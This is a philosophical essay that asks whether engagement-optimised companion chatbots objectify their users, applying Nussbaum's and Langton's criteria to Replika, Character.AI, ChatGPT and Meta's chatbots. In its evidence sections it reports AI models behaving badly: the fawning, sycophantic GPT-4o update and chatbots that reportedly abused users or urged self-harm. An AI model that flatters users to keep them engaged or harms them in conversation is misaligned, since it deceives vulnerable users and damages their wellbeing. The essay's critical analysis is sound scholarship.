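# Whether companion chatbots built for engagement objectify their users: applying Nussbaum's and Langton's criteria

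## The ten criteria and the products they are applied to

Objectification is the treatment of a human being as a thing. The term comes from feminist theory, especially Catharine MacKinnon's and Andrea Dworkin's criticism of pornography, and most philosophical writing about it still concerns sex. Companion chatbots are conversational AI products that companies design, or that people use, for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika and Character.AI are among the best known. Their makers earn money from people who often come to them for companionship, which invites the familiar complaint that the company uses its customers, or cares about their feelings only so far as they pay. The theory of objectification is meant to make such complaints precise, but it is less clear how well it can do so when one party to the relationship is a computer program.

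*Objectification*, by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (1995), is still the most systematic analysis of the concept. On her account, to objectify is to treat a human being, who is not an object, as if she were one. Treating a thing as a thing therefore does not count, so a user who insults a chatbot objectifies nobody, provided the chatbot really is a thing. Treating a thing as a person is the reverse error, personification. The definition also leaves open whether objectification is wrong, and Nussbaum holds that some of it is harmless and some even welcome.

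Nussbaum distinguished seven ways of treating a person as a thing. In 2009 another philosopher, Rae Langton, added three more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Objectification* lists all ten. The table gives Nussbaum's criteria first, then Langton's.

| Criterion | The objectifier treats a person as | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumentality | a tool for the objectifier's own purposes | A man befriends a colleague to get an introduction to her boss |
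| Denial of autonomy | lacking self-determination | Grown children choose a new flat for their perfectly capable father |
| Inertness | lacking agency, and perhaps activity too | Officials clear a flooded street and never suppose that the residents could help |
| Fungibility | interchangeable with other people or with things | A client fails to notice that the agency has sent a different cleaner |
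| Violability | having no boundaries that others must respect | A passenger elbows through a crowd as if through a hedge |
| Ownership | something that others can own, buy or sell | One football club sells a player to another |
| Denial of subjectivity | something whose experience and feelings one may leave out of account | A nurse changes a dressing while chatting to a colleague and never asks whether it hurts |
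| Reduction to body | identical with a body or its parts | A choreographer refers to a dancer as "the legs" |
| Reduction to appearance | primarily a look, or an impression on the senses | A newspaper covers a minister's speech by describing her jacket |
| Silencing | unable to speak | A waiter asks a man's wife what the man in the wheelchair would like to eat |

Silencing can also be subtler than in the waiter's case. A person may speak audibly while her words fail to count as the act she intends. McGowan (2009), in a review of Langton's *Sexual Solipsism*, explains that this happens when hearers systematically fail to recognise what a speaker means to do, so that they do not take a woman's "no" as a refusal. McGowan adds that this is hard to prove, because one would have to show that the hearer did not recognise the refusal, rather than ignoring it or thinking it insincere.

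Langton's work also complicates the second criterion. McGowan notes that some objectifiers depend on the other person having a will. A sadist, for example, wants the victim to feel terror, which a mere thing cannot feel. Someone can therefore violate a person's autonomy without denying that she has any.

### The pen and the painting

Before turning to people, Nussbaum considers how the seven features relate to one another in two actual objects, a ballpoint pen and a painting by Monet. People treat a pen in nearly every way on the list. They use it as a tool and assume that it has no will or feelings and stays where they put it. They own it, and can replace it with another pen or, at times, a word processor. Only violability is doubtful, because snapping pens in half is wasteful, though Nussbaum does not think the worry rises "to great moral heights".

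Like a pen, a Monet painting lacks autonomy, does nothing, belongs to someone and feels nothing. But no other painting can take its place, and its surface is so precious that treating it as freely as a pen would be vandalism. Nussbaum also thinks it is an open question whether the painting is simply a tool for the people who enjoy it.

So an object can have some of these features without the others. A thing's lack of autonomy does not imply that one may treat it as a mere tool, and owning a thing does not imply that it is replaceable or may be broken. Nussbaum's word processor is a good tool precisely because it is not inert. The Grand Canyon has no feelings to consider, yet people need not think of it as property.

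The most important of these separations for chatbots is between instrumentality and a lack of concern for feelings. Nussbaum observes that the first does not entail the second, because the purpose of using something may require attention to its experience. A company could build software that follows a user's moods with great care and still be using her as a tool, so evidence of attentiveness does not refute the charge of instrumentality.

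Some of the criteria are connected. Autonomy is in one sense the most demanding, because treating something as autonomous seems to rule out treating it as a tool, as inert, as property, or as something whose feelings do not matter. It seems compatible only with treating it as interchangeable with other autonomous agents and perhaps, as defenders of consensual sadomasochism argue, with treating it as violable. Good evidence that a company respects its users' self-determination would therefore count against several of the criteria being met.

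Instrumentality can be wrong even where denying autonomy is acceptable. Parents rightly deny small children a good deal of autonomy, and pet owners do the same with their pets, but it would be wrong to treat a child or a pet merely as a tool.

Nussbaum then applies the list to human cases, and each meets a different combination of criteria. In Marx's account of factory work, which Nussbaum uses without endorsing, the employer denies the workers' autonomy, uses them as tools, cares little about their feelings and can replace them with other workers or machines. But he does not treat them as inert, because he pays for their activity. A chatbot company also depends on its users' activity and gains nothing from an inactive user, so an assessor who looked only for passivity would miss most of any objectification present.

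### How many features are enough

Nussbaum declines to say how many of these features objectification requires, because she thinks people's use of the word is too unclear. She calls it "a relatively loose cluster-term", since people sometimes treat one feature as sufficient, though more often several are present when they apply it.

The refusal is honest, but Evangelia Papadaki, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, finds the resulting conception too broad. Anyone who takes a taxi uses the driver as a means of getting somewhere. If that is enough, nearly everyone objectifies nearly everyone, and the word no longer distinguishes objectification from ordinary dealings with people. Raja Halwani wants to narrow the conception in a different way, by counting only behaviour towards a person and never merely seeing her in a certain light. He would sooner say that the cases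 Nussbaum calls benign involve no objectification than perform "mental gymnastics" to show that they do and that it is all right.

The taxi problem is acute for commercial products. Every bakery treats its customers partly as a means to income, and so does every chatbot maker. If one feature in any degree were enough for objectification, it would be true that a companion app objectifies its users, but this would not distinguish the app from any other business.

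One remedy is to define objectification more strictly. Another is to keep the wide definition but ask separately whether a product treats its users in one of the ten ways and whether it wrongs them by doing so. The second remedy suits an assessor better because it lets people agree on what a design does before they argue about its ethics. Meeting a criterion is therefore never enough to show that a product wrongs its users. Whether it does depends on consent, context, and whether the company merely uses people, without treating their own ends as a limit.

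Nancy Bauer doubts that a list of this kind can work. The argument appears in *What Philosophy Can't Teach Us about Sexual Objectification*, a chapter of Bauer's 2015 book *How to Do Things with Pornography*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises it, the term "sexual objectification" makes sense within a worldview in which women suffer systematic disadvantage and certain ways of depicting them make it worse. The term "lights up" the phenomenon for people who have come to see the world this way, so they recognise it without criteria, and no criteria will pick out the same thing for anyone else. Bauer concludes that a philosopher who sets out the marks of objectification is bound to miss it.

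Wieland (2015), reviewing Bauer's *How to Do Things with Pornography*, reports that Nussbaum's account is one of those Bauer criticises. Bauer would rather begin from the experience of living among other people, which leaves everyone open to their objectifying judgement and which sometimes leads people to invite it. Wieland finds this a better starting point but cannot make out what the alternative would look like in practice, and asks how anyone would measure its success.

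Bauer's argument seems to defeat one use of the list. Someone who had read a companion app's specification, but no user's account of living with it, could apply all ten criteria and still not understand the complaint. But the argument also gives a reason to keep the list. The people who have to decide what happens to such a product, who might include an engineer, a regulator and a man in love with one of its characters, do not share a way of seeing the world, and "you will know it when you see it" gives them nothing to discuss. The criteria break one large disagreement into smaller ones, some of which evidence can settle, such as whether the company changes a feature when users say it distresses them, or whether a request to stop ends the conversation. Nussbaum claims only that the seven features are "at least signposts of what many have found morally problematic". On that reading, an assessor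 has a reason to look harder at a product that meets a criterion, but cannot clear a product just because it meets none.

### Companions, assistants and personas

Current companion chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from large amounts of text to produce fluent replies. These products give the model a persona, which is the character the chatbot presents, including its name, voice, looks, history and professed feelings.

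*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes Character.AI as a platform where users browse characters made by other people, including romantic partners, figures from fiction, mentors and therapists. Users can also create their own by specifying a name, a personality and some rules of behaviour. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) reports that Replika users customise an avatar, name it and choose whether it is to be, for instance, a friend or a romantic partner. Voice calls and a memory of past conversations give the relationship continuity. Replika opened in 2017, had 2 million users early the next year and had more than 30 million by August 2024.

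A good deal of chatbot companionship takes place outside the apps that are marketed as companions. The data firm Appfigures counts roughly those apps, which BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track* describes as ones where people talk to ready-made or user-made characters meant to embody a personality. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 101 users of Replika and 101 of ChatGPT, which OpenAI presents mainly as an assistant for practical tasks, and interviewed 30 people. All of those surveyed had spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot for at least a month. Some used Replika to help with writing, and some confided in ChatGPT. With both products, people liked the emotional tone and personal replies, as well as qualities that no friend has, such as constant availability and endless tolerance.

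The researchers picked heavy users, so their study shows how an assistant turns into a companion but not how often this happens. They cite earlier work on the frequency, in which around a fifth of ChatGPT users used it for social and emotional company and around a tenth of Replika users used it for practical help. They also note that when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users complained so widely that the company temporarily brought it back and began making its successor warmer.

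People's stated reasons for using a chatbot are not a reliable guide either. Zhang and colleagues asked 1,131 American adults on Character.AI for their main reason for using it, and 11.8% chose companionship. When the same people described the relationship in their own words, 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Of the 237 who shared their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. Some of this is surely storytelling, as the researchers acknowledge, since a user who plays a scene with a fictional lover need not take the character for a lover. Even so, an assessor who relied on product labels or users' stated reasons would leave out many of the people whose treatment is in question.

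### How many people use them

The widest recent survey, which Gallup carried out with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital and published in November 2026, covered about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Opinions varied widely by country. Among respondents with an AI companion, almost half of the Australians rated the relationship as high in quality, compared with 12% of the Poles.

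Young people who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness leads people to the chatbot, the chatbot affects their social lives, or something else explains both. Still, about 93% of the respondents had at least one strong friendship in person.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, puts companion chatbot use at 27% of American adult internet users. This figure rests on a broad definition, which includes anybody who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, the first of which is amusement. Within this group, only 20% had turned to a chatbot when they felt lonely and 9% had used one for romantic chat, or roughly one in twenty and one in forty of all adult internet users. The survey sampled 1,000 people from an online panel and has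 a margin of error of 3.68 percentage points (Rainie and Husser, 2026, methodology).

Romantic use is more common among young people. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* describes a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30, which found that 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly talked to a romantic AI companion.

Of the companion users in the Elon survey, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 64% had used Google's Gemini, but only 8% had used Character.AI. Many respondents used more than one chatbot, and the survey does not show which of them each person confided in, but the figures make it unlikely that specialised apps account for most of the companionship. Some users turn a general assistant into a character themselves. In the survey, 19% had given their chatbot a name, 16% had adjusted its personality, 16% had assigned it a gender and 31% considered it a friend.

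### Income, time and return visits

Companion apps earn money from their users, and some also earn it from advertising. Users pay by subscription or through single in-app purchases. According to Gadget Review's *AI Companion Apps Hit $120M as Digital Relationships Go Mainstream*, they pay for premium features, longer conversations and more control over the character. Jacky (2026), in *April 2026*, explains that the data vendor Insightrackr counts both in-app purchases and in-app advertising when it ranks "AI social apps" by revenue. Character.AI is one of the products it analyses.

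BusinessGhana, citing Appfigures data, reports that by July 2025 people around the world had downloaded companion apps 220 million times and spent $221 million in them, or about a dollar per download. The top tenth of the apps took 89% of the revenue. Gadget Review, citing the same data, reports that revenue per download rose from $0.52 in 2024 to $1.18 in 2025. The average of a dollar suggests that most downloads bring in very little and that apps depend on revenue from the minority of users who stay. These figures are more than a year old, and they leave out what OpenAI or Google earns from people who use a general assistant for company.

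Whether a companion app gains from keeping people talking depends on how it makes money. Advertising pays by the view, so more minutes bring in more revenue. A company that sells longer conversations profits from their length directly. Once a user has paid a flat monthly subscription, an extra hour of talk earns the company nothing and adds to its computing costs, and its income depends on whether she renews. An assessor therefore needs to know how a particular product makes its money before inferring what its designers had reason to want.

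In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, to explain, among other things, how they "monetize user engagement" and how they develop and approve characters. The orders are part of a general study with no specific law enforcement purpose, so they are not evidence that any of the seven did wrong. The inquiry covers makers of both general assistants and companion apps.

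In the Commission's question, engagement means how much people use a product. Companies measure it by, for example, session length, number of messages and return visits. Engagement optimisation means choosing or training a design by how much it increases that use. Retention is narrower and refers only to whether users stay. A retention pattern is a design feature that keeps users from leaving or brings them back. For example, a message from the character after two days of silence might bring a user back.

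Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It is a trait of the model's replies, not of the business, though the two may be connected. Drawing on earlier research, Zhang and colleagues write that chatbots are often sycophantic and subtly persuasive, and link this to unlimited personalisation and design aimed at engagement.

In the survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 35% of companion users said that their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much, 27% that it sometimes wants to keep them talking, and 6% that it sometimes discourages them from talking with other people. These are impressions, and users who see only the conversation can recognise flattery without being able to tell why it is there. The 27% attribute the wish to keep them talking to the chatbot, but if anyone has that wish it may well be the company,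 and nothing on the screen would tell users so.

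## Who treats the user as an object: the company, the model or the character

Each of the ten criteria describes something one party does to another, so an assessor has to name the objectifier before applying any of them. This is easy with a husband or an employer and harder with a chatbot. In July 2025, Stuff (2025) described guidelines, seen by Business Insider, for a Meta project that would let chatbots send people unprompted messages. BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged* quotes a sample message in which a character called "The Maestro of Movie Magic" offers suggestions for a movie night. Anyone can create a character with AI Studio, Meta's tool for building chatbots. A language model writes the message, and Meta's design causes it to be sent. If the message treats its recipient as a tool, the objectifier might be the character, the model or the company.

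### Three candidates

The character could be said to treat the user as an object because the user deals with nobody else. Flattery, insults and pleas all come in its voice, and users address it by name. The objection is that a character does not exist outside the text, so it has no purposes that a user could serve.

Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) develop this second thought in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*. They borrow the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory that people engage with fiction the way children play make-believe, using the book as a "prop" that determines what is true in the game. With a chatbot, the prop is the generated text, which changes as the user replies. In one of their cases, a 28-year-old woman called Ayrin set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo. Ayrin did not believe that Leo was real, but said that "the effects that he has on my life are real". On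 this theory, Leo can mistreat Ayrin only in the sense that Macbeth murders Duncan. The distress that follows is real, though, so it makes sense to look for someone outside the story who is answerable for it.

The model is a stronger candidate because it produces every reply, and usually no employee reads a reply before the user does. A single model can also voice thousands of characters. If they all flatter users, the cause is probably the model or its instructions, and rewriting one character will not fix it. The objection is that a model may be incapable of treating anyone as an object, or as anything else.

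The company plainly has purposes, earns money from the product and can change it. But it is distant from the particular sentence that did the damage, and the user may have done more than anyone to bring that sentence about. It can also be hard to pin down who "the company" is. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* against Character.AI names three defendants: the firm Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas Adiwarsana. Google licensed the firm's technology in 2024 and rehired the founders, but a spokesman told Reuters that Google had no part in developing Character.AI's products (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*).

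Companies can also be sold. Character Technologies is now in bankruptcy proceedings, where 40 attorneys general filed a notice in October 2026. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they fear that a buyer could reverse the firm's voluntary limits on minors' access. A finding that "the company" treats its users well or badly should therefore specify which company it means and when.

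### Whether a model can treat anyone as a thing

Nussbaum speaks of "seeing and/or treating" a person as an object, which leaves it unclear how much depends on the objectifier's state of mind. The philosopher Sally Haslanger makes a great deal depend on it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Haslanger's account, one person objectifies another only if four conditions hold:

1. The objectifier views and treats the other as an object for satisfying the objectifier's desire.
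2. Where the objectifier desires the other to have some property, the objectifier forces her to have it.
3. The objectifier believes that she has the property.
4. The objectifier believes that she has it by nature.

Each of Haslanger's conditions involves a desire or a belief. If language models have neither, they cannot objectify anyone in her sense, however cruel their output. Voinea and colleagues similarly hold that chatbots lack, among other things, true regard for the user's well-being. But a lack of regard is not enough for objectification. A thermostat takes no account of anyone's feelings, and it would be odd to say that it denies their subjectivity.

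The opposing view is that conduct is enough. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, draw on two philosophical sources for it. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argue that an artificial system can be an agent through what it causes, without human-like mental states. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" means predicting a system's behaviour by assuming that it acts on beliefs and desires. Someone who holds this view could say that a model treats a user as a tool if the best way to predict its replies is to assume that it aims to prolong the conversation to her detriment.

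Halwani's definition, which counts only behaviour towards a person, gives the conduct view less support than it appears to. It rules out objectification by attitude alone, but it does not follow that behaviour without any attitude is objectification, since a definition written for human beings may rest on the assumption that whoever is behaving has a mind. Halwani's reason for the restriction is that the problem with objectification is its impact on the objectified. This reason fits the conduct view better, because a user may feel the same impact whatever attitude, if any, is behind the words. But an impact on a person is not enough for objectification, since a falling branch can have one too.

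Instrumentality is another difficulty for the conduct view, because the criterion requires the objectifier to treat someone as a tool for its *own* purposes. It is hard to say what the model gains when a chatbot keeps someone talking for an extra hour, but a company that sells advertising or longer conversations can earn money from it.

An experiment by Yun and colleagues shows that users can attribute to a chatbot a purpose that came at least partly from its designers. The researchers built a companion chatbot called Day and gave it conversational strategies that they did not at first disclose. Over a month, 22 adults talked with it for about 75 hours in all. When Day kept probing one subject, participants perceived an intention behind it, and some felt pushed. When it abruptly changed the subject, they thought it was deliberately taking over the conversation. One participant said that it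 "has a mind of its own". The researchers then showed participants Day's instructions and the profiles it had built of them. Some found this empowering, while others stopped enjoying the chatbot once they saw how it was controlled.

An assessor can apply the criteria without a settled theory of machine minds by describing a model's replies in their terms, for instance as ignoring a refusal, and attributing the purpose to whoever trained, instructed and released the model. This approach would need revising if models turned out to have interests and attitudes of their own.

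### The character, the product and the author

Nussbaum faced a similar problem with novels. In Henry James's *The Golden Bowl*, Adam Verver and his daughter Maggie contemplate their spouses as if they were priceless antiques in a collection. Nussbaum thinks Adam and Maggie come close to evil, but she does not accuse the novel of objectifying anyone, because it leads the reader to criticise them. She contrasts it with a pornographic novel in which the hero violates a sleeping woman. The rest of that book treats women just as the hero does, so Nussbaum criticises the text as well as the character.

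Nussbaum uses a distinction from the literary critic Wayne Booth to keep these judgements apart. Booth distinguishes the narrator and other characters from the implied author, which is the sense of life that the text as a whole embodies, and from the real author, who wrote the book. The real author has many properties that the implied author lacks, and may lack some that the implied author has. A critic judges a text as a whole by asking what desires and projects it awakens in its readers.

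For a companion chatbot, the persona corresponds to the narrator or character, the product as designed to the implied author, and the company to the real author. Suppose a user asks for a sneering pirate captain who treats his crew as cargo. The captain objectifies the crew, including the user in her role as cabin boy, but the product may only be producing the story she asked for. It is more worrying when the character is tender in every line but the product as a whole encourages the user to arrange her evenings around it. An assessor who searched those transcripts for cruelty would find none. Booth's point about real authors also applies, since a product may seem caring when the company is indifferent, or clumsy and cold when the people who made it care a good deal.

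The comparison holds only up to a point, because characters in the novels Nussbaum discusses objectify other characters, whereas a chatbot's character speaks to a living person. The user is both a figure in the story and its reader, so words meant for the figure can hurt the reader. Voinea and colleagues call this "leaky" fiction and argue that companies design the leaks. Chatbots remember past conversations and appear in windows that look just like the ones people use to message friends. They generally lack anything like the chapter headings or loading screens that remind people they are entering or leaving a story.

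A chatbot also has no single text to judge as a whole. All readers of *The Golden Bowl* read the same words, but each chatbot user gets a different text, which stays unfinished as long as she keeps typing. "The product as designed" can therefore only mean the range of conversations that the design makes likely. An assessor has to take a representative sample of those conversations rather than rely on a few striking screenshots.

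Users who create characters share the authorship with the chatbot. Ayrin specified that Leo should be "dominant, possessive, and protective yet sweet and naughty", and ChatGPT added details, including that Leo had two other lovers. A user who designs a character to demean her may be one of her own objectifiers. The philosopher Sandra Bartky accepts that a person can objectify herself. But the women Bartky has in mind learned to see themselves as objects from the society around them, so a user's choice of a demeaning character does not settle who is responsible for objectifying her. The company still has a part too, because, as Voinea and colleagues point out, companies decide on a chatbot's initial personality and on which topics are off limits. In Meta's case, a member of the public may have invented the character, but Meta had it write to the user first.

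Booth's scheme is hardest to apply when training produces behaviour that nobody chose. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, gave users fawning replies even where nothing called for agreement. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI quickly replaced the update with an earlier version. Unlike a novelist, who writes whatever flattery is in the book, a company can find flattery in its model that nobody asked for.

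But people chose to release that version and later to withdraw it. Voinea and colleagues base their case for corporate responsibility on this continuing control. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, which readers linked to a number of suicides, he could do little except issue a revised edition. A chatbot company can watch how people use its product and change it within days. Replika's makers noticed that their chatbots were sexually harassing users and updated them to reduce erotic roleplay. So even if nobody originally chose a behaviour, a company that knows about it and leaves it in place has chosen to keep it.

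Voinea and colleagues apply a modest standard, under which a company is morally responsible for harm if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen it and taken steps to reduce the risk. A company can be responsible for harm without objectifying anyone, just as a careless driver can be responsible for injuring a pedestrian without treating the pedestrian as a thing. To establish objectification, an assessor must also show that the company treated its users in one of the ten ways, for example by learning of their distress and giving it no weight.

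### Objectification without a hostile person

Many people who build companion chatbots believe that they are helping lonely people, and some surely are, but this does not settle how the company treats its users. In Marx's account of factory work, an owner can use workers as replaceable tools without disliking them. Nussbaum notes that Marx even allows that employers keep some awareness of their workers' humanity, and that the system at least nominally protects their physical safety. The objectification lies in what the arrangement requires of the workers and what it does not take into account.

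Nussbaum argues that slavery uses people as tools even where an owner and a slave become friends. Aristotle explained that the owner is then a friend of the slave as a human being, not as a slave. Chatbot users can delete the app, and their position should not be likened to a slave's, but an institution can likewise use people as tools even when individuals within it are kind to them. A designer may feel sympathy for users while the company counts them only as "daily active users" in its targets. If a hundred of them leave and 105 others arrive, the figure improves, whoever they are. The target makes users interchangeable, though, like Marx's workers, they must be active to be counted.

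Counting users proves little about whether a company objectifies them, since every business counts its customers. It matters more whether the users' interests can outweigh those numbers in the company's decisions, which is also the test for mere use. An assessor who attributes objectification to the company still has to name the people responsible. Bartky writes that the power that presses women to look feminine belongs to "everyone and yet no one in particular". Power in a company is less diffuse than in a culture, because somebody approves each release.

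Halwani and the philosopher Timo Jütten both hold that objectification does not require hostility, but for different reasons. On Halwani's account, an engineer who privately despises lonely users objectifies nobody until the contempt affects what the product does. Jütten argues in *Sexual Objectification* (2016) that the core of sexually objectifying women is imposing on them a social meaning that marks them as there to be used, rather than actually using them. This imposition damages their autonomy and equal standing even if nobody goes on to use them.

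Jütten's example, taken from Linda LeMoncheck, is a wife who gives in to her drunken husband's advances and feels that she is only an object to him. Jütten argues that the husband wrongs her in two ways: he uses her without caring what she wants, and he acts on the idea that a wife owes her husband sex. That idea would wrong her even if he always fell asleep before anything happened. In a society without it, his behaviour would be "merely mere instrumentalization". As long as such ideas circulate, a man who merely uses a woman for sex imposes the status of sex object on her, whether or not he means to.

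Jütten is writing about women under gender inequality and does not offer the theory for other groups. Applying it to people who talk to chatbots would require an argument that society has imposed a comparable meaning on them. Without that argument, most complaints against companion apps would be about mere use, which Jütten would not call objectification. The theory better fits a girlfriend character who is always willing, because she may reinforce a meaning that society imposes on women, including women who have never opened the app. The people objectified would then be women in general, not the app's users. Jütten's concept is also always a criticism, whereas Nussbaum's allows for harmless cases. An account centred on conduct is easier to use for judging how a product treats its users, because an assessor can observe conduct.

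Intent still matters because instrumentality requires a purpose. An assessor must be able to say what the company was using people for, though the purpose may be as ordinary as meeting a quarterly target. The company's knowledge also affects how much it is to blame, since having had no warning of a harm is a defence.

### Evidence of how a company treats its users

The table ranks six kinds of evidence by how much each can reveal about a company's purposes. A training objective is the measure used to reward some replies over others during training. A system prompt contains the standing instructions a company gives the model before the user's first message.

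| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal documents that record a decision | What the company knew, which aims it weighed and which prevailed | Leakers and litigants select them, and a draft may never have taken effect |
| Training objective | Which replies the company rewarded | Companies seldom publish it, and training also produces behaviour that nobody aimed at |
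| Test metrics | What the company compared before choosing a version | A company may measure return visits without deciding on that basis |
| System prompt | What the company told the model to do | The model may not comply, and the prompt omits whatever training instilled |
| Outputs | What users received | The user may have steered the conversation, and one transcript may be untypical |
| Allegations in a lawsuit | Where to look for the other five | The plaintiff is trying to win |

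For someone who wanted to know what users experience, a large, systematic sample of outputs would come first instead, because a memo that shows good intentions doesn't help a user whom the chatbot has just insulted.

The best-documented case concerns the same GPT-4o update. In November 2025 the New York Times published an account based largely on interviews with employees, part of which appears in The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). That March, OpenAI's leaders had begun to receive puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. According to Khaleej Times, which ran the same report, engineers made many versions of the model for the April update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results.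 One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. Slashdot, quoting the report, adds that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model and that the company overruled them.

In October, after OpenAI had made its chatbot safer, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition. He wrote that the safer version was not connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

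This is strong evidence that OpenAI considered return visits in its choices and overrode an objection from its own staff. It is weaker evidence of mere use, because the versions in the test had already done well on safety, users preferred HH, and OpenAI withdrew the update once the fawning became obvious. The Times wrote that the company "inadvertently" destabilised some users' minds, and nothing in its account suggests that anyone wanted this. The October memo is more troubling in one respect, because by then OpenAI knew that a version that drew people back could harm some of them. Even so, a target for daily users does not show what the company would have refused to do to reach it.

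The leaked guidelines for Meta's unprompted messages came from Alignerr, a firm that labels training data. According to the guidelines, as quoted by Stuff, the project was meant to give users something of value and "ultimately help to improve re-engagement and user retention". The word "ultimately" suggests that the value to users was a means to retention, though one sentence in a contractor's guidelines is weak evidence. Meta confirmed that it was testing the feature. BusinessGhana reports that a chatbot would follow up only if the user had started a conversation within the previous 14 days and had sent at least five messages. These limits spare people who showed no interest, but they also direct the messages to the users most likely to reply.

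Internal Meta documents weaken the defence that nobody chose how the chatbots behave. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to technology companies that these documents revealed Meta's approval of AI assistants that "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). Their letter concerns a written permission, so this behaviour was not an accident of training. Other evidence would be needed to show whether Meta gave that permission to increase engagement.

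Lawsuits supply more accusations than proof. Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependency. The states coordinated their suits, used the same lawyers and filed long identical passages, so their complaints do not count as independent findings.

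Kentucky's complaint alleges that Character.AI's design puts engagement ahead of children's well-being. Smalley (2026), reporting on the complaint for The Record, highlights a remark attributed to Shazeer on a 2023 podcast, about the fun of releasing something to "let people use it however they want". The remark could express indifference to what happens to users or respect for their freedom to decide what the product is for, and it isn't enough on its own to tell which.

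The version of the complaint that Kentucky filed in October 2026 quotes chats in which characters abused users and encouraged them to harm themselves. Horwitz notes that it is unclear how these chats arose, so they show that the product could produce such messages, but not how often it did or who steered the conversations that way. The complaint also cites a March 2025 email in which a user told Character.AI's help centre that a chatbot had turned aggressive and told the user to jump off a bridge. If the email is genuine, the company had been told of the problem by then, and its response would reveal more about how it treats its users than the chat does.

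## Instrumentality: when using users for attention becomes mere use

A company that earns money from lonely people's conversations can argue that it uses its customers only in the way a passenger uses a taxi driver, which few people think is wrong.

Papadaki (2012) points out in *Understanding Objectification* that Immanuel Kant tells people to use humanity "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means", which permits them to use one another as means. Kant meant by humanity a person's capacity to choose ends rationally and pursue them. Under his rule, a passenger may use a taxi driver to get somewhere. Whether the rule forbids a particular use of someone therefore depends on what "merely" means.

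According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Leslie Green argues that people have to use one another because they need each other's skills, company and bodies. He adds that the greatest fear of people who are old, severely disabled or chronically unemployed is that they are no longer of use to anyone. He objects only to using a person without respecting her as an agent with purposes of her own.

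### Tools and mere tools

Nussbaum gives the example of lying on the bed with her lover and using his stomach as a pillow. She sees nothing wrong with this, provided that he consents (or, if he is asleep, that she reasonably believes he would not mind), that it causes him no pain, and that in the relationship as a whole she treats him as more than a pillow. She objects to "treating someone primarily or merely as an instrument".

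The condition about the whole relationship is the hardest for a company to meet. In Nussbaum's example, the lover whose stomach is used as a pillow can tell whether he is more than a pillow from the rest of the couple's life together. A chatbot company usually deals with a user only through the product that earns its money, so evidence that she is more to the company than a source of income has to come from that product, particularly from what the company does when her ends conflict with its income.

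Papadaki objects that Nussbaum uses "instrumentality" both for treating a person as a tool and for treating her as nothing more than a tool. Papadaki calls the latter "extreme instrumentality", which means the same as mere use. She also disputes Nussbaum's view that it is worse than the other ways of treating a person as a thing. She argues that Nussbaum compares people whom others treat as nothing but tools with lovers who briefly deny each other's autonomy during an embrace. Papadaki considers this comparison unfair because an extreme denial of a person's autonomy can also deny her humanity. If Papadaki is right, an assessor who finds no mere use still has to check for the other forms of objectification on Nussbaum's list.

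Most companies probably fall between the innocent passenger and the tyrant. McLeod (2003), in *Mere and Partial Means*, argues that feminist writers followed Kant in concentrating on women whom others treat wholly as objects, and so overlooked partial objectification. She suspects the partial kind is now more common in the West. In one of her cases, a patient at a fertility clinic lost fifteen pounds from the stress of a single treatment cycle. The staff praised her "good response" to the drug that induced ovulation and paid comparatively little attention to the weight loss. They gave her well-being some weight and saw her as more than a number in the clinic's success rate, but they gave her well-being too little weight compared with the result they wanted.

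One could call the staff disrespectful rather than objectifying. McLeod distinguishes the two: a person can be disrespectful without thinking of anyone as a thing, whereas objectification makes someone into an object, wholly or partly, at least in the objectifier's mind. It is hard to know whether the clinic's staff saw their patient that way, and harder still with a company. McLeod's account is useful to an assessor because it allows for degrees, so a company can consider its users' ends and still give them too little weight.

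### A test for mere use

Suppose a taxi driver charges by the minute and takes the long way to the airport. The passenger still catches her flight, and the driver may be charming. But the driver chose the route without regard to her purpose, except for the need to keep her from noticing the detour. If she had asked for a night tour of the city, the same route at the same price would have been good service.

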